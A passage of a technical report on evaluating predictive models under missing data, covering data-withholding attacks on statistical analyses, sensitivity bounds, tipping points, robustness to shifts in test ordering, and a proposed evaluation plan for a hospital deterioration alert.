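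Keeping the model secret can backfire as a defence. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, 2025) analyses a setting where people don't know the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. The decision-maker can then make many times more mistakes than if it had published the classifier. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) presents a method that jointly chooses the classifier and how much of it to reveal. Both papers concern people who can alter their inputs, so they offer only indirect evidence about people who can omit inputs but not alter them.

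### Hiding part of the training data

Someone who supplies training data may be able to leave values out even if they can't falsify them, for instance because each sensor digitally signs its readings. Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues (2023) call this adversarial missingness in *Deception by Omission*. In their threat model, the attacker sees the complete data and hides some of the values, and an analyst uses the rest to learn which variables influence which. The attacker wants the analyst to miss a real causal link. An auditor with independent data may check the result, so the attacker also tries to keep the learned model otherwise close to the truth and to limit the share of values that are missing.

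In a simulation with three variables, deliberately hiding 27% of the values removed the chosen link in every trial, with every learning method the researchers tried. Deleting the same share at random from the same variables never removed it. On 853 real biological samples with 11 variables, deliberately hiding 13.9% of the values removed the link in 70% to 100% of trials, depending on the method, while random deletion removed it in 15% to 100%. The 100% for random deletion came from a method that probably never detected the link in the first place.

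The attack's advantage over random deletion was smaller in a simulation with six variables, where the attack hid 70% of the values for two variables. With so little data left, random deletion sometimes removed the link too, and both the attack and random deletion usually failed against some methods.

In *Exploiting the Data Gap*, Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024) attacked ordinary regression, which estimates how strongly each input is related to an outcome. They chose an input with a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, and aimed to make that effect look insignificant. In data on California house prices, the input was an area's median income.

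When the attacker knew how the analyst would handle the gaps, the attack worked on all four data sets. It usually hid between 4.5% and 18.1% of the chosen input's values, though one attack hid 40.2%. Random deletion at the same rates always failed. In an illustration with two inputs, hiding 8.4% of one input's values made its effect disappear. The model's accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 83.1%, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would probably have missed the attack.

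The attacker in these experiments had a lot of information, and a wrong guess about the analyst's method could make the attack fail. Attacks designed for an analyst who fills gaps with the average often failed against other methods. Those designed for an analyst who discards incomplete records worked better against other methods. A popular form of multiple imputation was the most resistant, but attacks still succeeded against it on two of the data sets.

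Existing defences helped little. They compare training records with trusted data and discard those that seem least useful. On the housing data, the effect became significant again only after the analyst discarded 30% of the records. On data about wine quality, discarding half of the records did not restore significance.

A tester can still look for warning signs by repeating the analysis with several ways of handling gaps, and by checking the key relationship against a small complete sample from another source. Disagreement between the results doesn't prove that anyone withheld data on purpose, because natural MNAR gaps can also cause it.

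### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

Training for the worst case can reduce accuracy in ordinary use. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) compared Globerson and Roweis's worst-case method with classifiers trained for average deletions. On digits with missing pixels, one of the average-case classifiers made fewer errors at every level of deletion, and the paper concludes that it is better to prepare for the average case. If the pixels disappeared at random, as in the original digit experiment, that result is unsurprising and is little evidence of how the methods would perform against an opponent. But it is a good reason not to assume that an opponent caused every gap, since some gaps have ordinary causes, such as a hospital laboratory losing samples.

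When an opponent is withholding information, a worst-case test is more realistic if it limits the opponent's knowledge, access and resources. Globerson and Roweis needed such a limit because an opponent who can delete every input leaves nothing to classify. The spam filter with inputs worth 3, 1, 1 and 1 shows how much these limits matter.

| The opponent | How often the message gets through |
|---|---|
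| Knows the points and can delete any two inputs | Always |
| Knows only that the 3-point input is one of a certain two, and can delete both | Always |
| Knows nothing about the points and can delete any two inputs | Half the time |
| Knows the points but can't delete the 3-point input | Never |
| Knows the points but can delete only one input | Never |

Partial knowledge of the filter is as dangerous as full knowledge, so its owner can't rely on secrecy. An opponent who can send test messages and see which ones get through could also work out the filter's points. Limits on what an opponent can withhold are often easier to establish than limits on what they know. A lender that gets repayment histories directly from a credit bureau, for example, knows that applicants can't leave them out. Opponents are also limited by their own goals, since a spammer who deletes every word about the product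 is no longer advertising it.

If nobody is hostile and the cause of the gaps is unknown, the tester has to set the limits using knowledge of the process that produces the gaps. If there is an opponent, a tester who is unsure of a limit can vary it and report where the model begins to fail. This filter, for example, withstands the deletion of any single word but not of every pair. The test still covers only deletion, and a real spammer can also misspell words or add harmless ones.

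## How far off could a test result be if its assumptions are wrong?

A tester who doesn't know the missingness mechanism can vary the assumed one and measure how much the result changes, as with the limits on the spammer. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. It is necessary because testers can rarely tell from incomplete records which mechanism produced them.

### Two mechanisms, one set of records

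Suppose a hospital's records for 1,000 patients contain 720 normal lactate results, 80 high ones and 200 empty fields. At least two explanations fit.

| Explanation | High results missing | Normal results missing | Results in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory loses a fifth of all results | 20 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 80 high, 720 normal |
| High results are more likely to go missing | 120 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 80 high, 720 normal |

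The gaps are MCAR in the first case and MNAR in the second, and the second hospital has twice as many patients with high lactate. The records are identical. The general reason is that

P(X) = P(X | M = 0) × P(M = 0) + P(X | M = 1) × P(M = 1)

With enough patients, the records determine every term on the right except P(X | M = 1), the distribution of the unrecorded values. Any choice of that distribution fits the records equally well. If other inputs are always observed, the same formula applies within each group of patients who share the same values of those inputs, so an analyst can't use the records to distinguish MAR from MNAR either. Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*, state that no test can distinguish the two.

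An extra assumption can change this. An analyst who assumes that lactate follows a symmetrical bell curve could check whether the recorded values look like that curve with its upper end cut off. But the conclusion then depends on the assumed curve, and lactate values may simply be lopsided.

Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, because a million patients would show the same proportions. Dominitz and Manski (2025) make this point about surveys in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that adding respondents at the same response rate doesn't reduce the problem, and that only a different kind of data or an assumption can.

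### Assuming nothing about the missing scores

Test results can have gaps too. Suppose a language model takes a test of 1,000 questions, and 80 of its answers have no score. It got 736 of the other 920 right, which is 80%. If u is the share of the 80 unscored questions that it would have got right, its accuracy on the whole test is

accuracy = 0.80 × 0.92 + u × 0.08

Since u must lie between 0 and 1, the accuracy lies between 73.6% and 81.6%. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) recommends starting any analysis of missing data with bounds like these, because they need no assumption about why the data are missing. The distance between the bounds always equals the missing share, here 8 percentage points.

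Reporting 80% assumes that u, the accuracy on the unscored questions, is also 80%. The reported figure could be up to 6.4 points too high but at most 1.6 points too low. In general, if a share m of the questions is missing, a reported accuracy r can be too high by up to r × m and too low by up to (1 − r) × m. Leaving out unscored questions can therefore overstate a strong model's accuracy by more than it can understate it.

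The usual margin of error doesn't cover error from wrong assumptions. For 920 scored questions, the margin is about 2.6 points either way. A hundred times as many questions would shrink it to about 0.3, but the bounds would still be 8 points apart.

There are good reasons to suspect that missing scores are MNAR. A model may run out of time on questions that are hard for it, which it would often have got wrong. Even a server failure may be more likely to interrupt hard questions, because they run for longer.

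Some evaluation methods adjust for question difficulty. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, from only the available scores. Because other models' scores show how hard a question is, this kind of method can allow for a model's missing scores on hard questions, but not for timeouts that happen mainly when the model was about to answer a question of average difficulty wrongly.

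The tester also has to decide whether a score is really missing. If the test is meant to show how often users get a correct answer, a timeout or an unwarranted refusal is a failure and scores zero. If all 80 cases are of that kind, the accuracy is exactly 73.6%. If the grading software crashed after the model had answered, a true score exists and the bounds apply. ICH E9(R1), an international guideline on the statistics of clinical trials, similarly distinguishes values that nobody collected from values that don't exist. Rubinstein and colleagues give the example of a diabetes study in which some patients die before doctors can check them for the disease.

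The bounds narrow if the tester can limit how many of the gaps are informative. Rubinstein and colleagues treat missing outcomes as a mixture of informative and harmless ones, in unknown proportions. Suppose the tester is confident that at most 20 of the 80 missing scores are missing for reasons related to the answers. The other 60 should then resemble the scored questions, with about 48 right, while the 20 could all be wrong or all be right. The accuracy then lies between 78.4% and 80.4%, even if the tester doesn't know which 20 they are.

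Many researchers dislike bounds because they can be too wide to use. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case analysis of survey non-response in 1954 but later played it down for this reason. Dominitz and Manski note that recent US election polls often have response rates below 2%, which would leave the bounds on a candidate's support at least 98 percentage points apart. Manski replies that wide bounds are an honest account of what the data show. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions give stronger but less believable conclusions. He considers MAR rarely credible outside ideal randomized experiments.

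By that standard, a random-deletion test is credible about the gaps it creates, because the tester made them with a random-number generator. The claim that gaps in actual use will be like them is doubtful. In the screening example, with 30% of results missing and no assumption about the mechanism, accuracy lies between 73% and 93%, and recall between 0% and 90%. The range for recall is too wide to help the hospital, so the tester has to rule out some possible mechanisms.

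### Shifted values and tipping points

One option is to start from MAR and move away from it in steps. Statisticians who analyse clinical trials often do this as follows.

1. Fill in each missing outcome as if it were MAR.
2. Make the filled-in outcomes worse by a fixed amount, the sensitivity parameter.
3. Repeat the analysis.
4. Increase the amount until the conclusion changes.

The tipping point is the size of the departure from the assumption at which the conclusion changes. The analyst only has to judge whether a departure that large is plausible, and doesn't have to know the true mechanism. In the language-model test, suppose a rival model has a score for every question and got 78% right. The first model stays ahead only if it would have got at least 44 of its 80 unscored questions right, or 55%. It got 80% of the rest right, so it would probably have reached 55% if the missing scores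 come from a crash in the grading software, but we can't safely assume that if they come from timeouts on hard questions.

The best-known early argument of this kind concerned smoking. As Jin, Ren and Zhou (2022) recount in *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models*, critics suggested that a genetic trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated that, to explain the link, such a trait would have to be nine times as common in smokers as in non-smokers. Nobody could measure the trait, but few people found a ninefold difference believable.

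For yes-or-no outcomes, it is more convenient to shift the odds than the probability, because the result then always stays between 0 and 1. Bakoyannis, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Intervals for Competing Risks Analysis*, did this with records from HIV clinics in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania. When a patient stopped attending, the clinics often didn't know whether the patient had died or only interrupted treatment. Staff traced some of these patients, but those they couldn't find may have been more likely to have died. The model for an untraced patient is

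log-odds of death = log-odds for a similar patient whose status is known + η

An η of 0 means the missing information is MAR, while an η of 0.7 means the odds of death are about twice as high for untraced patients. The data can't be used to estimate η, so Bakoyannis and colleagues either ask experts for a plausible range or calculate a "robustness interval", the range of η over which a finding stays statistically significant. Their main findings on what predicts death and interrupted care held over a wide range of η.

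This interval is symmetrical around zero for ease of calculation, which can make a finding look more fragile than it is. The interval is short even if the finding would disappear only when untraced patients were much less likely to have died, although experience with tracing suggests that they are more likely to have died.

The hospital example also has a tipping point. When 30% of results are missing at random, the odds that a sick patient has no result are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. If the odds among the sick are k times as high, recall becomes

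recall = 6.3 / (7 + 3k)

| k | Sick patients without a result | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 (doctors test the patients who worry them) | 10% | 81% |
| 1 (random loss) | 30% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 39% | 55% |
| 1.87 | 44% | 50% |
| 3 | 56% | 39% |
| 21 (very ill patients cannot take the test) | 90% | 9% |

If the hospital needs to detect at least half of its sick patients, the tipping point is about 1.87, comparing the sick with all patients. If the total number of missing results stays at 300, fewer healthy patients lack a result, and the odds of lacking one are then about 2.2 times as high for the sick as for the healthy. A report should state which comparison it uses.

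A factor of 2.2 is well within the range of real differences. In the Bordeaux accident records that Catoire and colleagues studied, the odds of a missing blood-oxygen status were about 3 times as high for the severely injured as for the others. The hospital therefore can't treat 63% as a safe estimate of recall. If it has outcomes for its untested patients, it should count how many were sick instead of guessing k. The tipping point is more useful to a developer who wants to sell the model to hospitals that don't have those outcomes.

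### A limit on hidden causes

The calculation above needed to know which patients were more likely to lose a result. A more general approach limits the influence of anything unrecorded, whatever it may be. Its usual form is the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006 for studies where unrecorded factors influence who gets a treatment. Having a missing value can take the place of getting a treatment. Let U stand for everything relevant that is not in the record, such as the missing value, the eventual outcome or how ill the patient looked. The model then assumes that

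1/Γ ≤ odds(M = 1 | X_obs, U) / odds(M = 1 | X_obs) ≤ Γ

The sensitivity parameter Γ is at least 1. When Γ = 1, unrecorded facts make no difference and missingness is ignorable. When Γ = 2, they can at most double or halve a patient's odds of a gap. If 30% of similar patients have a gap, the chance for any one of them lies between 18% and 46%. In the screening example, that puts recall between 48% and 74%.

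Bertsimas, Imai and Li (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data*, show that this limit has a simple interpretation as a reweighting of the observed cases. For missing values, Bayes's rule gives

P(value | missing) / P(value | observed) = odds(M = 1 | value) / odds(M = 1)

The right-hand side lies between 1/Γ and Γ, so the missing cases look like the observed ones after each observed case is given a weight in that range.

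In the language-model test, 20% of the scored answers are wrong. If Γ = 2, the share of wrong answers among the 80 unscored questions could be anywhere from half to twice that, or 10% to 40%. The model would then have got between 48 and 72 of them right. The table compares this range with the results of other assumptions about the same questions.

| Assumption about the unscored questions | Accuracy on the whole test |
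|---|---|
| None | 73.6% to 81.6% |
| Γ is at most 3 | 76.8% to 81.1% |
| The model is up to 30 points less accurate on them, and no more accurate | 77.6% to 80.0% |
| Γ is at most 2 | 78.4% to 80.8% |
| At most 20 of the 80 gaps are informative | 78.4% to 80.4% |
| They resemble the scored questions | 80.0% |

The third row is an example of what Dominitz and Manski call a bounded-variation assumption, which they have applied to people who don't answer election polls. The lead over the rival model with 78% holds under the last three assumptions but not the first three. The tipping point is Γ = 2.25.

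A single limit for everybody can be hard to justify. Jin and colleagues describe an unrecorded factor that follows a bell curve and steadily raises or lowers the log-odds of treatment. In one version, it changes the odds by less than a factor of about 7 for 95% of people, but no finite Γ covers everyone, because a few people will exceed any limit. A doctor's impression might influence testing in this way, with a small effect for most patients and a decisive one for a few. Jin and colleagues propose limiting the average strength of the hidden influence instead, so that a few extreme cases don't make the analysis uninformative. However, this average is harder for a clinician to judge than "at most twice the odds".

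### Changing how doctors order tests

A tester may want to know how a particular change, such as a hospital ordering fewer tests, would affect a model. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes such changes with a few adjustable numbers. In its main example, half the patients are sick (Y = 1) and half are healthy (Y = 0). Doctors order a test (O = 1) for 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. Results average 0.5 for sick patients and −0.5 for healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The model uses the test result and whether a doctor ordered the test, and it is right for 75% of patients.

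Let η(Y) be the current log-odds that a doctor orders the test. The log-odds after the change are

η(Y) + s, where s = δ₀ + δ₁ × Y

The number δ₀ raises or lowers testing for everybody, and δ₁ adds a change for the sick. Together, they can produce any combination of testing rates strictly between 0 and 100%. The robustness set is the set of changes the tester considers plausible.

No new data are needed to estimate the model's accuracy after a change. The tester gives each existing patient the weight

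w = e^(s × O) × (1 + e^η) / (1 + e^(η + s))

This is the new probability of the patient's actual status (tested or untested) divided by the old probability. For example, setting δ₀ = −1.05 and δ₁ = 0 reduces the share of patients tested from 50% to 30%. The table follows from the set-up that Thams and colleagues describe.

| Patients | Share before | Weight | Share after | Model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
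| Sick, tested | 37% | 0.67 | 24% | 93% |
| Sick, untested | 13% | 1.91 | 26% | 0% |
| Healthy, tested | 13% | 0.42 | 6% | 31% |
| Healthy, untested | 37% | 1.21 | 44% | 100% |

The model's accuracy falls from 75% to 69%, mainly because there are more untested sick patients, whom it always calls healthy.

Unlike weighting under MAR, this method can make missingness depend on the outcome, because the tester knows the outcome of every test case. But it assumes that the data include everything driving the change, and that the patients who lose their test resemble the untested patients with the same disease status. If doctors stop testing the mildest cases first, the weights will be wrong.

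### Finding the worst plausible change

The tester can then search the robustness set for the change that does the most harm. Thams and colleagues suggest showing this change to experts, who tighten the limits if it is unrealistic. Their example repeats this process for three rounds.

| Limits | Worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every healthy patient gets a test and no sick patient does | 16% |
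| δ₁ between −1 and 1 | Nobody gets a test | 50% |
| δ₁ = 0, and testing falls by at most 20 percentage points | 30% of patients get a test | 69% |

The model and data are the same in every row, so a worst-case figure means little without the limits behind it.

With two adjustable numbers, a computer can try a grid of values. With many, the search becomes difficult, because accuracy can rise and fall irregularly as the numbers change. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the average loss with a quadratic formula:

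loss after change δ ≈ current loss + δᵀG + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the list of adjustments, and G and H describe how the loss changes as the adjustments first move away from zero. The tester can estimate both from existing data. For a uniform change in testing, G is the average covariance between the loss and test ordering among patients with the same disease status. If testing helps the model more than it hurts, G is negative, and less testing raises the loss. A computer can quickly maximize this formula while keeping the overall size of δ within a limit λ.

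The formula is accurate only for small changes. In the hospital example, it gives an accuracy of 68% for δ₀ = −1.05, close to the true 69%. For δ₀ = −3 it gives about 34%, but the true figure is 55%. Even if testing stopped altogether, the model would still be right about every healthy patient, so its accuracy couldn't fall below 50%.

Thams and colleagues tested the search on a classifier that guesses gender from artificial images of faces. They could adjust 31 numbers, such as the share of older women who are bald, and generate new images to measure the true effect of any change. The classifier's original accuracy was 91.2%. The table shows averages over 100 simulations.

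| Limit λ | Search method | True accuracy after the change | Estimate from the quadratic formula | Estimate from weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Quadratic formula | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| 2 | Weights | 88.9% | – | 82.1% |
| 10 | Quadratic formula | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% |
| 10 | Weights | 59.6% | – | 13.0% |

Searching with weights gave very misleading estimates, probably because the search tends to pick changes whose estimated accuracy is too low by chance. The most reliable procedure was to find a harmful change with the quadratic formula and then estimate its effect with weights. On average, that estimate was off by at most about 2.5 points, even at λ = 10. In one simulation with λ = 2, the change found this way did more harm than any of 400 random changes of the same size, so trying random changes would have missed it.

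### The worst part of the existing data

A tester may not want to describe the change with a formula at all. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, look for the part of the existing test data on which a model does worst. The tester chooses the size of this part, which variables may change and which must keep their current distribution. For instance, test ordering might change while the mix of patients stays the same. If W is the variable that may change, Z is what stays fixed and the part is a share q of the data, the worst-case loss is the maximum of

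(1/q) × E[h(W, Z) × loss]

where h is the share of each kind of record that the search keeps. For every value of Z, h must average q, so the search can't select older patients if Z includes age. When Subbaswamy and colleagues looked for the worst 60% without this restriction, the ages of the selected patients differed a lot from those in the full data. With the restriction, only test ordering changed.

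The hard part is choosing q. Thams and colleagues applied the method to their own example, holding disease status fixed. In that example, 27% of healthy patients had a test and 27% of sick patients had none, so the worst 20% can consist entirely of tested healthy patients and untested sick ones. This represents a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. The worst 50% represents a hospital that tests 54% of healthy patients and 46% of sick ones, which would still be very odd. The worst 80% is more believable, with 34% and 66% tested, and the model's accuracy on it is about 69%.

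This is partly because Thams and colleagues set up the comparison so that test ordering can depend directly on the disease. In Subbaswamy and colleagues' medical example, Z contains the patient information that doctors use to order a test. The search then can't vary test ordering between sick and healthy patients whose records are the same. That rules out the absurd hospital, but also doctors who act on signs that nobody recorded.

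Searching for the part of the data where the model performs worst can reveal a weakness that nobody thought to put into a formula, while a formula makes it easier to exclude changes that no hospital would make. Neither method can show how the model would perform in circumstances absent from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of using only emergency-department records to predict performance in intensive care.

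### Choosing a plausible range

All of these methods need a limit that can't be estimated from incomplete records. One way to choose it is to measure the effect of the recorded inputs. For example, a tester can estimate each patient's odds of a gap with and without age. If leaving out age never changes the odds by more than a factor of 1.6, then Γ = 1.6 allows for an unrecorded factor as influential as age. This comparison makes Γ easier to interpret, but it doesn't prove that the unrecorded factors are weaker. A doctor's impression of a patient may have far more effect than age on whether the patient is tested.

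Experts can also suggest limits. It is better to ask a doctor what share of sick patients might go untested than to ask for a value of δ₁, because the share is easier to judge. Thams and colleagues recommend showing experts the testing rates in the worst case alongside the model's accuracy. However, people who see the accuracy may be tempted to reject any change that makes the model look bad. Asking for the limits before showing the accuracy would avoid this.

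Dominitz and Manski are sceptical of also assigning a probability to each possible mechanism, because there is often little credible basis for doing so. A range requires less of the experts than a full set of probabilities, but a confident expert can still make it too narrow.

Differences between sites are often the best guide, because they show changes that have actually happened. If similar hospitals test between 30% and 60% of their patients, a tester can convert those rates into a range for δ₀, since each overall rate corresponds to exactly one value. To set a range for δ₁, the tester also needs to know how many sick and healthy patients each hospital tested.

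Combining data from several sites can also narrow the bounds on an unknown quantity. In an example from Manski, three clinicians' records put their patients' chance of survival at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. If the true chance is the same for all three, it must lie in every range, so it is between 50% and 60%. The narrowest range, 40% to 70%, doesn't tighten this result, because the other two already limit the chance to 50% to 60%. A tester could do the same with a model's accuracy at three hospitals, if it is reasonable to assume that the accuracy is equal at all of them. If the ranges don't overlap and the samples are large, that assumption must be false.

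### When to distrust the weights

The effective number of cases measures how much precision weighting loses. In the example where testing falls from 50% to 30% of patients, 1,000 weighted patients give about as much precision as 825 unweighted ones. Even in the unrealistic example of a hospital that tests only healthy people, the effective number is about 270. When a decision is yes-or-no, the weights can't get very large as long as both choices are common in the data, because no weight can exceed 1 divided by the old probability of the choice that was made.

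Weights also multiply when several inputs change. Suppose doctors order ten such tests, each depending on the disease but otherwise independent of the others, and all ten become less common in the same way. The 1,000 patients are worth only about 117, and with twenty tests they are worth about 10. An estimate for a full clinical record can therefore be unreliable even if each change is modest.

Changes in continuous quantities cause trouble sooner. Thams and colleagues work out a simple case in which the average of a bell-shaped input moves by δ standard deviations and the tester uses weights to estimate the new average. The variance of that estimate from n cases is

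(e^(δ²) × (1 + 4δ²) − δ²) / n

With 1,000 cases, the standard error is 0.11 for a move of one standard deviation, 0.96 for two and about 17 for three, when the true answer is 3. The quadratic approximation has a standard error of about 0.6 for the move of three. It is also unbiased here, but only because the quantity happens to change in a straight line.

Capping the largest weights doesn't fully solve the problem. When Thams and colleagues capped them at the 99th percentile in another simulation, the variance fell but the typical estimate moved further from the truth. A tester who uses weights to estimate worst-case accuracy should therefore also report the effective number of cases. If that number is very small, the result depends on a few patients, and the tester would learn more by narrowing the range of changes or collecting records from a hospital that already works that way than by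 running a more elaborate search.

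## How can a stronger evaluation be built?

Ordinary records seldom include the reason a value is missing and never include the value itself, so a tester who wants realistic gaps has to plan for them. Most parts of the six-step plan below come from published work, but the combination is new, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

| Step | From published practice | New proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the decision | – | Choose test conditions that could change the decision |
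| 2. Log masks and reasons | Standard codes for why a value is absent | Record the mask at the moment the model runs |
| 3. Draw a causal diagram | Diagrams in which the mask is a variable | Include the model's own effect on the gaps |
| 4. Build the masks | Each of the five kinds below | Run all five at the same rate for each input |
| 5. Fix metrics and pass marks | Separate results by mechanism and group | Decide beforehand what follows from each result |
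| 6. Report | Frameworks for reporting missing data | A one-page template |

### The decision, the log and the diagram

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to switch on an alert that uses age, pulse, blood pressure and lactate to predict which emergency patients will need intensive care. It needs to know how many deteriorating patients the alert would miss, both now and after a foreseeable change, such as a new rule for ordering tests. If the hospital were choosing between two alerts instead, it would want to know the selection regret.

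The log should record which fields are missing when the alert runs. A lactate result that arrives three hours later fills the field in the final record, so a tester who works from final records will underestimate how often the alert runs without a lactate result.

Staff should also log the reason for each gap. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, publishes codes for this. The November 2026 version of the list had 15 codes, with separate ones for a value that the source was asked for but doesn't know and a value that will probably arrive later. An older release, HL7's *FHIR Release 3 (STU)*, defines "not asked" to mean that the workflow didn't lead to the value being known. For lactate, that could mean that the doctor saw no need for the test or that nobody had time to do it. The hospital should therefore add its own codes to separate such cases, and check a few dozen entries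 with the people who made them, since busy staff may pick the first option in the menu.

*Beyond Random Missingness* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes four clinical causes of missing data that a log could separate. Nurses measure vital signs on a schedule, staff measure more often when a patient gets worse, monitoring stops while a patient is moved, and an abnormal result leads to further tests.

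The tester can then draw the causes as a diagram, with the mask as a variable of its own, as Catoire and colleagues do. For the alert, the main arrows might be:

- illness → doctor's impression → whether anyone orders lactate
- illness → lactate value
- illness → intensive care
- broken analyser → lost result
- alert → whether anyone orders lactate

The gaps caused by the broken analyser are missing completely at random (MCAR), while those that depend on the doctor's impression are informative. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, so the doctors and nurses who order the tests should check the diagram.

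Once the alert is running, staff may order lactate for the patients it flags, or stop ordering it for those it doesn't flag. Switching the alert on can therefore change the mechanism the tester has just studied, so the hospital should compare its logs from before and after the launch.

### Five ways to remove the same amount

Suppose the developer has 10,000 complete test records from a study that measured lactate in every emergency patient, 1,000 of whom deteriorated. At the hospital, 40% of patients have no lactate result. For privacy, the hospital shares only its masks and each patient's age, sex and pulse. The tester tries five ways of removing lactate from 4,000 of the complete records.

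| Condition | How to choose the 4,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Random deletion | By chance |
| Replayed masks | Copy each mask from a real patient at the hospital |
| Modelled cause | Remove lactate more often from patients whom a doctor would probably not worry about |
| Changed mechanism | Remove lactate from everyone under 50, as if the hospital had adopted an age rule |
| Worst mechanism within limits | Find the most harmful choice in which deteriorating patients have at most twice the odds of a missing result that others have |

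The number of deletions has to be the same in every condition, or the tester can't separate the effect of why data are missing from the effect of how much is missing. Zhao and colleagues hid exactly ⌊rT⌋ readings in a series of length T at rate r, whatever the pattern. They also fixed the random seeds so that every classifier was tested on identical gaps. When several inputs can be missing, each input's rate should be the same across conditions, or one mechanism might seem more damaging only because it removes lactate more often and pulse less often. The tester can then repeat the comparison at other rates.

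Each condition has published precedents. Khan and colleagues modelled causes and changed the mechanism between training and testing. Thams and colleagues searched for the worst mechanism within limits. *Missingness in Eligibility Criteria for Target Trial Emulation in EHR* describes plasmode simulation, which resamples real patients to keep the relationships between their recorded traits realistic, then imposes a known mechanism for missing data. For vehicles, Possenti and colleagues provide 94 routines that add faults to recorded data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. The faults have four severity levels and can last several frames in a row, and the toolkit labels every faulty frame with its cause.

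To see how the conditions can differ, suppose the alert detects 90% of deteriorating patients who have a lactate result and 50% of those who don't. If a is the share of deteriorating patients without a result, overall recall is 0.90 − 0.40a.

| Condition | Deteriorating patients without lactate | Recall | Chance of deterioration if lactate is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 40% | 74% | 10% |
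| Replayed masks, copied from any patient | 40% | 74% | 10% |
| Replayed masks, matched on pulse | 29% | 78% | 7% |
| Modelled cause | 16% | 84% | 4% |
| Changed mechanism | 25% | 80% | 6% |
| Worst mechanism within limits | 55% | 68% | 14% |
| Hospital's own records, checked later | 10% | 86% | 2.5% |

The modelled cause assumes, based on interviews with doctors, that deteriorating patients' odds of a missing result are a quarter of other patients' odds. The changed mechanism assumes that a quarter of deteriorating patients are under 50. In a real test the 50% would also vary, because the deteriorating patients whom doctors overlook probably look healthier than other deteriorating patients. The tester therefore has to run the alert on every set of masked records instead of relying on this formula.

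A hospital that knows its patients' outcomes should also run the alert on its own unaltered records. This best measures how the alert performs today, but it doesn't show how the alert would perform if data were missing for different reasons.

### What replayed masks leave out

Replaying real masks seems to guarantee realism, and several studies have done something similar. *Filling the G_ap_s* (2021) uses hourly pollution readings from 437 monitoring stations in China, about a quarter of which are missing. To create a test, it hides a reading if the reading at the same hour and day of the following month is missing. *Sequential Multiple Imputation for Real-World Health-Related Quality of Life Missing Data* finds 163 different patterns of gaps in real answers to 11 questions about patients' health, and uses these to shape its simulated gaps.

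Replay preserves the arrangement of the gaps. If a power cut takes ten stations offline for six hours, the copied mask hides data from the same ten stations for six hours. But replay doesn't preserve the link between a gap and the missing value. If a station tends to fail when pollution is extreme, a gap copied from next month to this month will fall on an ordinary day.

Copying hospital masks onto other patients at random gives the same result in the table as random deletion, because a mask from a healthy 30-year-old is as likely to be applied to a deteriorating patient as to anyone else. The copied masks improve on random deletion only by keeping gaps together, as when lactate and several other results go missing at once.

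A tester can do better by copying masks only between similar patients. Suppose 2,500 of the 10,000 patients have a fast pulse, including 600 of the 1,000 who deteriorate. At the hospital, lactate is missing for 16% of patients with a fast pulse and 48% of the others. If the tester copies masks only between patients with the same kind of pulse, the number of deteriorating patients without lactate is

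0.16 × 600 + 0.48 × 400 = 288

With matching, the share is 29%, compared with 40% without it and 10% in reality, so matching removes only a little over a third of the error. The rest of the error remains because doctors also act on signs that nobody records. If the hospital also shared outcomes, matching on them would bring the share to 10%. Even then, the copied masks would remove data from typical deteriorating patients, whereas the data actually missing are from deteriorating patients who looked well.

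*Assessment of predictive performance in incomplete data* used a more flexible form of matching. It sorted the gaps in a set of blood markers into five patterns and looked for recorded traits related to each, such as sex, alcohol intake and which survey the person took part in. It then used logistic regression to estimate who was likely to have each pattern, and imposed the patterns on 1,258 complete records in their original proportions. For two of the patterns, no recorded trait passed the study's threshold, so the study assigned those patterns regardless of a person's traits.

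The complete records also need to come from patients who resemble those who will use the system. *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records* drew 100,000 patients at random and replaced each with the patient of the same sex and closest age and body mass index who had results for all 28 of the most common laboratory tests. But test ordering depends strongly on illness, so someone with all 28 results has probably been more ill than a typical person of the same age, sex and build.

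Some testers hide additional values in incomplete records instead of using complete ones, but they can hide only values that somebody recorded. *Missing Pattern Recognized Diffusion Imputation Model for Missing Not At Random* (2026) points out that these extra gaps follow a different distribution from the original ones, so they can't reveal the values that were originally missing.

It is easy to check whether artificial masks resemble real gaps in length and timing, but a close match would not show that they reproduce the cause of those gaps. *A Unified Variational Imputation Framework for Electric Vehicle Charging Data* (2026) draws the lengths of its artificial gaps from real ones, places them on days of the week and in seasons when gaps are common, and then measures how much the two differ. Masks could match the real gaps in length and weekday but still miss a tendency for the busiest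 chargers to lose data.

### Metrics and pass marks

Before seeing any results, the tester should choose the metrics and say what the hospital will do if the alert passes or fails. Suppose the hospital requires a recall of at least 80% under its present practice and at least 70% under any mechanism within the stated limits. If the alert meets only the first requirement, the hospital will switch it on but count how many deteriorating patients have no lactate result, because by the formula above, recall falls below 70% when more than half of these patients lack one.

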